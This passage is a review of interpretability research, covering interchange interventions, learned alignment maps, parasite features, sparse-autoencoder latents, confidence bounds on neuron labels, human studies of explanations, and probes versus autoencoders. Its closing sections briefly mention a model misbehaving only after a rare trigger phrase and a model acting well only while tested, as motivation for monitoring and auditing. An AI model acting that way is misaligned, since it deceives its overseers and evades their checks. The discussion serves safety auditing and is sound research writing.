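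This definition can't distinguish the two XOR formulas, because they are true under the same assignments. d'Avila Garcez and Odense leave hidden neurons out of the map, but including them would not help with the four-neuron layer. Its neurons always have the values in the table, so its states fit both formulas, whichever two neurons the output depends on. The definition covers only states that the network reaches by itself, while an interchange intervention creates a state that the network never reaches by itself, such as "a AND b" being 1 when b is 0.

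The encoding map also needs restrictions. For example, a neuron that is active only when both of its inputs are active computes AND if "active" means true. It computes OR if "active" means false, because its output is then inactive, and so true, whenever at least one input is inactive. If any map is allowed, any network encodes any formula. d'Avila Garcez and Odense compare this to the philosopher John Searle's remark that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, provided one can pair the wall's physical states with the program's states however one likes. They prefer maps that have some bearing on how well the network learns its data, but concede that nobody has stated general conditions for this.

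### Neurons with only two values

*Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for individual neurons. The network receives every combination of 0s and 1s as input, and a neuron fails if it takes more than two values, because "true" and "false" cannot label them all.

Li and colleagues trained ordinary networks to complete the truth tables of random formulas. These networks were about as accurate as the researchers' own model, which passes the test by design because it consists of logic gates. Only about 10% of the ordinary networks' hidden neurons passed, according to the abstract, but roughly 80% failed, according to the introduction. The researchers conclude that this casts doubt on the networks' ability to reason.

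That conclusion is too strong, as a small XOR network shows. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

The network's output is true if h₁ − 2h₂ is at least 0.5. The first neuron, h₁, can be 0, 1 or 2, so it fails the test. But "h₁ is at least 0.5" is the atom "a OR b", and h₂ is "a AND b". The output is false whenever h₂ is 1, and when h₂ is 0, it is true if h₁ is 1 or 2. Every interchange of either neuron therefore has the effect that the first XOR formula requires, so the network carries out that formula even though h₁ fails the test.

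A neuron can also pass for uninteresting reasons. One that never changes passes, and so does one that the output ignores.

### A map that fits anything

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance where an atom is, and the atom may involve several neurons. In a hand-built example from Geiger and colleagues, the atom "the first two objects are the same" corresponds to two neurons, max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), having equal values.

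Researchers often train a reversible map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which they reserve for the atom. For each interchange, a program converts the base and source representations, replaces the base's reserved coordinates with the source's, and converts the result back. Training adjusts the map so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original version, called distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation, which amounts to assuming that atoms are directions.

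Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- No two inputs have the same representation in any layer.
- Every layer has some representation that leads to each possible output.
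- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's inner values.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions suggest why this works. A flexible enough map can identify the exact input from its representation, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and move the representation to a place that produces the right output. The map then performs the computation that the test attributes to the network.

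The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not solve the task. In one task, a language model completes sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to", where the answer is "Ann". The algorithm has one inner value, whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps reached near-perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. Only the two largest models learn the task during training. The largest starts to solve it after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched this model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training.

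The choice of map also changes where an atom seems to be. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, but flexible maps worked equally well in both. Training doesn't always find the perfect map, though. For an algorithm that copies the first object, every type of map stayed near 50%.

The non-linear representation dilemma is that a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss atoms that the network stores in another way, but one who allows any map can find any algorithm.

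### Restricting the map

One possible solution is to test whether a map works on inputs unlike those used to train it. The flexible map failed when the test sentences about giving contained names that were not in the training sentences. In the experiment with Pythia, rotations did well only as the model itself learned the task. Sutter and colleagues (2025) find this suggestive, but they say they cannot justify choosing linear maps on those grounds and recommend deciding case by case.

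Geiger and colleagues accept a broad definition of implementation but deny that every implementation makes a good explanation. They describe a circuit that determines whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The circuit checks whether the first pair matches, but computes its answer directly from all four objects. A suitable map can still recover whether the second pair matches, by checking whether the value for the first pair equals the final answer. Under the broad definition, the circuit therefore implements an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results, although it doesn't compute its answer that way.

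Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces correctly. If the child does this by checking whether the two items are the same, the same steps should work for arrows once the child can tell up from down. Similarly, in a network, an atom for "the price is within the range" should still work when the price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars. This is a reason to prefer maps that follow how the network works, but it doesn't determine in advance which maps those are.

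### Even straight directions can mislead

The problem remains even if the map must be linear. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one atom. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output.

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and has no effect on the verb. The second determines the verb, "is" if negative and "are" if positive. Both words are singular, so "man" is (−2, −1) and "woman" is (2, −1).

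If we now treat the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) as the atom, its strength is −2.12 for "man" and 0.71 for "woman". Changing the strength for "man" to 0.71 moves its representation to (0, 1), and the verb changes to "are". The network does not use gender to decide whether the verb is plural, although the intervention seems to show that it does. The difference in strength between the two genders only set how far the representation moved along a direction that also changes the verb.

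Sutter and colleagues found such a parasite feature in the language model Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a free linear map on just two coordinates. This case is harmless because nobody would believe in a link between gender and plural verbs, but their second example is one that other researchers had proposed as a real mechanism.

In that example, Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, and the atom is "carry the one". The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not. If we copy the carry value from the second sum into the first, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. The map achieved this kind of change with high accuracy. However, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that shifted the answer by 10. The researchers could even use the carry direction to shift answers by amounts other than 10. For genuine subject-verb agreement,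 the two corresponding directions were aligned.

They then removed the plane containing both directions. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly seems to need the plane. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use the plane, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. It is also hard to define when two directions are unrelated, and Sutter and colleagues offer only sufficient conditions. Still, a successful swap is clearly not enough to show that a network uses a supposed atom, and removing the atom should also damage the computation.

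### Latents that respond to the look of reasoning

An atom may affect the output and still have the wrong name. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined latents that are much more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary web text. Other researchers had taken such latents to represent reasoning. The paper studied the 100 latents with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

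They required a reasoning latent to stay inactive on text that merely contains words typical of reasoning, and to stay active when the wording changes but the reasoning does not. To test the first requirement, they found the words and short phrases that activated each latent most and inserted a few into ordinary web text. This made 45% to 90% of the latents more active, depending on the combination.

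These figures include shifts as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and kept the strongest result. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, 23% to 66% of latents shifted by at least 0.8 standard deviations. A true reasoning latent might well respond slightly to "therefore", but latents with small shifts did not go on to the second test.

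Ma and colleagues asked the language model Gemini 3 Pro to guess what activated each of 248 latents that had passed the first test, and then to write two kinds of counterexample. The first kind was a text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and it counted if it activated the latent at more than half its highest level on real solutions. The second was a paraphrase of a solution that kept the meaning and the reasoning, and it counted if the activation fell below 5% of that level. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind.

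None of the 248 latents qualified as a reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". But a language model with ten attempts could probably find counterexamples to many accurately named latents too. The result would be more convincing if the same test had also been run on latents for something simple, such as Korean text. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for a chain of reasoning.

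Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders favor such cues because of the sparsity penalty λ. If the directions are at right angles, the penalty shrinks strengths by λ/2 and sets any strength smaller than λ/2 to zero. Suppose the word "wait" always uses the same direction, with strength 1, while the rest of the reasoning is spread evenly over 400 other directions. If this part also has a total length of 1, each of its directions has a strength of 0.05. With λ = 0.2, the strength for "wait" shrinks to 0.9 and the other 400 become zero, so only the word is still represented.

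A small steering test gave no sign that the latents help with reasoning. Strengthening one latent in Gemma 3 12B left accuracy on a mathematics contest at 26.7%, and strengthening two others separately lowered it to 20.0% and 10.0%. On a set of science questions, all three lowered accuracy, from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Ma and colleagues do not treat steering as a reliable test, because strengthening a latent for "wait" could change how a model writes without affecting how it reasons. They also leave open the possibility that reasoning may be spread over many latents, in which case no single one could be called a reasoning latent.

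### From a sample to a general claim

A label can also be wrong because it fits the neuron on the probing dataset only by chance. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) calculates how large this error can be. It adapts results from learning theory, because choosing a concept that fits a neuron resembles training a network to fit a concept. The calculation requires a finite list of concepts and probing inputs drawn independently from the distribution to which the label should apply.

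Suppose the score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the concept agree. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score of every concept on the list is within

r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

of its true score. Here |C| is the number of concepts and n the number of inputs. The concept with the highest measured score is then at most 2r worse than the best one on the list.

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 5%, r is 0.023. A longer list matters surprisingly little. Even with the 15 billion three-concept formulas in La Rosa and Gilpin's largest search, r would rise only to 0.037. The score and the frequency of the concept matter much more:

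| Score, with 1,000 concepts and 10,000 inputs | Margin r |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.02 |
| AUC, concept present in half the inputs | 0.05 |
| AUC, concept present in 1 in 1,000 inputs | 0.73 |
| IoU, neuron or concept present in 100 inputs | 0.23 |

The last two margins are too wide to be useful, since many reported IoUs are below 0.1. For IoU, only inputs where the neuron is active or the concept is present count towards n. Pixels in the same photo are not independent, so counting pixels instead of photos would make the margin look far too small.

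In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy converged fastest, even for a rare concept, but fast convergence does not make it the best score. In the rare case, the neuron was active on 5% of inputs and the concept was present in 0.1%. Accuracy was 95.1%, but a concept that never occurred would have scored 95.0%. The IoU of 0.018 describes the match much better.

Yan and colleagues also measure how much a label depends on the particular sample. They use the bootstrap, a standard technique that draws many new datasets from the original one, with repeats allowed, and they repeat the labeling on each. If the labeling gave "water" on 60 of 100 such datasets and "river" on 38, reporting only "water" would hide how close the decision was. Their method uses the repeated results to build a set of plausible concepts that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability, though the set can't include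 a concept that is missing from the original list. They report that experiments on artificial and real data support the theory.

Yan and colleagues call a label faithful if its concept has a high true similarity to the neuron. This similarity depends on when the neuron is active, not on whether the network uses it. Their guarantee also covers only inputs like those in the sample. For example, on a mixture of solutions and web text, a latent for the phrase "Let's break down" could match the label "reasoning" well and with a narrow margin, because the phrase and the reasoning usually occur together there. The guarantee would hold for more texts from the same mixture, but not for paraphrases that keep the reasoning and drop the phrase.

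## How much transparency do atoms and rules give?

A reader may gain little from an explanation even if its atoms match real concepts and the network computes with them. The rules may be too long to follow, or the atoms may leave out the behavior that matters most.

### How long a rule has to be

The rule "at least 10 of these 20 atoms are true" is short and easy to understand, but the shortest equivalent OR of ANDs has 184,756 clauses, one for each way of choosing 10 of the 20 atoms. If an input has exactly 10 true atoms, any clause that accepts it must require all 10, because a clause that left one out would also accept an input with only the other nine true. That clause then rejects every other input with exactly 10 true atoms, so each such input needs its own clause.

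An AND of ORs takes 167,960 clauses, which is hardly better. Intermediate definitions help much more. If T(i, j) means "at least j of the first i atoms are true", then

T(i, j) = T(i − 1, j) OR (T(i − 1, j − 1) AND atom i),

and 200 lines of this kind are enough for the whole rule. A computer can evaluate them easily, but a person reading them might never notice that they count to 10.

The length of a rule therefore depends on the available connectives as well as on the network. An M-of-N rule, like those of Towell and Shavlik, stays short. If some atoms count more than others, the natural connective is a weighted sum. The last layer of a classifier usually computes one already, so the explanation adds names for the atoms but no new logic.

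Logical connectives don't shorten the list of atoms a person has to read. A VisionLogic rule for the Swin network mentions about 1,200 predicates. At ten seconds each, reading the rule for one of the 1,000 classes would take over three hours. People seem able to handle far fewer items. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that supports a limit of 32 concepts per explanation. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16, and accuracy was highest with no more than 8. In an experiment with 100 people, reviewed in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), longer explanations slowed responses and lowered satisfaction. Explanations of single decisions can be short enough for people to follow, but even a large collection of them doesn't give an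 overview of the model.

### Can readers predict the model?

If an explanation helps people understand a model, they should be able to predict its outputs on new inputs. Geng and colleagues tested this for VisionLogic with 465 people. Participants studied photos with the model's outputs and, in most groups, explanation images. They then predicted the output for new photos without any explanation. ACE and CRAFT are earlier methods that also explain by visual concepts. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over three sessions:

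| Classifier | No explanation | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 68.2 | 68.7 | 60.5 | 85.3 |
| Otter or beaver | 89.0 | 85.5 | 89.4 | 98.1 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 85.7 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.8 |

VisionLogic helped participants a great deal with the husky classifier, which had a bias for them to discover. This is the only gain over no explanation that Geng and colleagues report as statistically significant. No method helped with the foxes, where participants had to understand the model's failures. Because the explanations were images, the study is better evidence for the atoms than for the rules that join them.

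*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with 1,150 people in which uninformative explanations made participants worse at predicting a classifier's output than no explanation did.

People can also predict a model's decisions well without knowing the reasons for them, so human prediction has the same weakness as fidelity, where the right outputs can come from the wrong reasons. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), only about half of the participants who predicted at least 80% of an AI's decisions could name the feature it used, though each half had only about a dozen people.

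Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. Concept explanations improved the predictions only slightly. Half of the test inputs were ones the classifier got wrong, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. Yet on several datasets the language models scored above 0.7 when they knew only the task and the class names, which means they shared many of the classifier's mistakes.

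Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents this, but the best-scoring "explanation" was then one that revealed the hidden name, such as "surgeon", and nothing about how the classifier works. A high score from a language model is therefore weak evidence that a person would understand the classifier better.

### Can readers judge and correct it?

A reader who can see which features a model uses still has to notice when they are bad ones. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people a simulated AI that classified photos of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Each decision came with five other photos that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was probably using the background, which is irrelevant to the danger.

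The participants hardly cared whether the background varied. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that could be chance. Only five clearly preferred varied backgrounds, although they had been warned in the instructions that too much similarity might mean the AI would fail on other images. A rule that names the background in words might alarm more people, because here they had to infer the problem from repetition.

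The most direct test is whether people make better decisions with concepts than without them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two such studies with 705 people in total. Participants judged whether emails were fraudulent in one study and told apart two species of sparrow in the other. The concept bottleneck models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and gave the right answer for eight of each person's ten items.

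| What participants saw | Emails correct | Birds correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing an answer. The further gain of two to four points from concepts was not statistically significant in either study. Concepts did help with emails that the model got wrong, where 68% of people's judgments were correct with fixed concepts, compared with 55% with only the answer.

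The main practical advantage of a bottleneck model is that people can correct its concepts, but about a third of those who could do so never did. In the bird study, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, so their corrections were sensible but left most mistakes in place. When the people who never changed anything were excluded, this group's accuracy on birds was 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone. The remaining participants may simply have been more careful, though the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

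*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports on studies with 12 dermatology clinicians and 104 lay people who played blackjack. Concept models led people to agree with the model more often, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The groups were small, with about 13 people each in the blackjack study. More agreement can also lead to errors, since the skin model was wrong on 30% of the images that the clinicians saw.

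Rules may be especially good at producing such agreement. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, user studies found rule-based explanations persuasive even when the AI was wrong. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), people who believed an AI was accurate were most confident in their decisions after seeing rules, though only slightly more confident than after seeing counterfactuals (changes to the input that would alter the output). Not everyone finds rules clear. In the loan-decision study in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants called rules useful and easy to understand, while 12 found them hard to understand and missed the reasoning behind them.

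### What the atoms leave out

In all these studies, people could judge only what the explanation contained. The usual measure of what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses is the share of the variance it leaves unexplained, which can look tiny. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance.

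In that model, however, almost all the variance lies along a single direction. It comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few neurons at a few tokens and often depend little on the text. If one direction carries 99.9% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of everything else still explains 1 − 0.001 × ⅓, or about 99.97%, of the total. Across the models that Delisle and Tan tested, the SAEs missed from 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, with the highest figure in Qwen.

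Part of the loss is avoidable. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output. This cut the missing share by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models. In models with a strongly dominant direction, replacing the original representation with the SAE's reconstruction also did up to 44% less damage.

The share of variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct does not measure how much of the network's behavior it misses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the highest-variance direction in a layer had no effect on the output beyond the first token, even though an SAE used 593 latents for it. It also describes a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues in which a low-variance part of a representation had a large effect. They split the representation of a concept into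 a small part, made from 16 directions that each make a particular word more likely, and the rest. The small part held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for the same part of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%. An SAE could therefore reconstruct most of a representation and still miss the part that matters for the output, though the report did not test whether SAEs do.

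Other measures track the model's computation instead of the variance. In one study that Shi and colleagues review, researchers used 10 million latents to trace how an 18-layer language model gets from input to output. Measured by strength, 39% of the influence ran through error terms, which stand for whatever the latents missed. In another study, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that their diagrams of latents gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable. The figures measure different things, so they can't be averaged.

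More latents help, but perhaps only up to a point. For Gemma 2 9B, another 2024 model, researchers fitted the unexplained share of the variance with the formula

0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317),

where N is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. The floor is an extrapolation from the sizes tested, and a different method might get below it. Larger SAEs also tended to have trouble with the same texts as smaller ones.

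Rare dangerous behavior may well be in the missing part. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a trigger phrase that appears in one text in a million. Since SAEs in the artificial tests mostly learned the common features, this phrase is unlikely to get a latent.

One remedy is to train SAEs on the texts where the danger is likely to be. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on a single domain explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than general ones. However, a researcher has to suspect a domain before training an SAE on it.

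### Concepts that have no word

A network may also use concepts that its latents capture but its readers can't name. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to expect this. Even a language model 1% the size of GPT-3 predicts the next token better than people do, and other networks predict the structure of proteins, which people can't do unaided. A network may also solve a familiar task in an unfamiliar way. One small transformer learned to use a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves, to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers understood its method only in retrospect.

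Some surprising concepts are easy to name. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognized fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and anyone who notices that pattern can call it "fingers". The Fourier method, however, takes some mathematics to describe, and a pattern in proteins might have no description that is both short and accurate. An automatic name for it, such as "technical text about proteins", would then be true but almost useless.

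In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed coining new words for concepts that people and models do not yet share. A good new word should be general enough to use in many contexts and precise enough to be informative. To demonstrate this, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its responses and another that makes them more varied. In both cases, people already had the concept and the model learned the word. It would probably be harder for people to learn a concept that only the model has, and nobody could learn a new word for each of the 131,072 latents in a large SAE.

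### Known and unknown dangers

In AI safety, if someone can specify the danger in advance, a linear probe trained on labeled examples of harmful and harmless requests is an obvious alternative to an SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, summarize two large comparisons. On 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the representations. In a test with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts better than the SAE. Prompting or fine-tuning a model also worked better than steering it with SAE latents.

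The detection result makes sense because an SAE computes its latents from the representation, so they can't contain information that the representation lacks. Shi and colleagues report that classifiers trained on these readable latents also did worse on average with unfamiliar data, few examples, or wrong labels, although they did better on some individual datasets.

After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority. In one of its own tests, linear probes had also done better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

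Peng, Movva and colleagues, three of whom also proposed the atomic theory, think SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. In one study they cite, researchers trained an SAE on news headlines, picked the latents that best predicted reader engagement, and had a language model name them. Each name became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more engagement. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

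A faulty latent does less harm in this kind of work than in a detector. Once researchers have taken the idea of "protests" from a latent, they can label the headlines directly and check whether the pattern is real. A detector that relies on the same latent would repeat all of its mistakes.

The same approach can help with auditing. When researchers applied it to human ratings used to train chatbots, they found that raters often preferred toxic responses and marked down those that emphasized environmental sustainability. Another team traced how a language model wrote a rhyming couplet and found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the second line began. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and interventions confirmed it. A probe could have detected this too, but someone would have had to think of training one for "rabbit".

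"Unknown" here means that the researcher does not know which concept is the answer, though the concept may be familiar once named. The method still depends on names, so it does not help with concepts nobody can describe. Its supporters also concede that the division is not strict, because SAEs have recently had some success with known concepts, especially when cost matters. Someone who thinks the most important dangers are already known could reasonably prioritize probes.

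Other tools describe a model's activations in free text. LatentQA, which Barez and colleagues cover in their survey, does this with a fine-tuned language model. Its answers are not limited to a fixed list of atoms, and they can state relations such as who did what to whom, which a plain sum of directions loses. But a fluent answer might reflect the describing model's prior knowledge more than the content of the activations. The language models that Poché and colleagues tested similarly relied on general knowledge when they predicted classifiers. With an SAE latent, anyone can at least compute the activation and compare it with the latent's name.

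Barez and colleagues argue that looking inside models is necessary because behavioral tests can miss a model that acts well only while people are testing it. They find it unclear whether current methods are good enough for such cases, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks.

An auditor can use SAE latents to find suspicious concepts, check them on labeled examples, and then train a probe to monitor them. A positive finding can be convincing because the auditor can test it without the SAE. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of safety, because a dangerous concept may have been too rare to get a latent, or its latent may have a harmless-sounding name.
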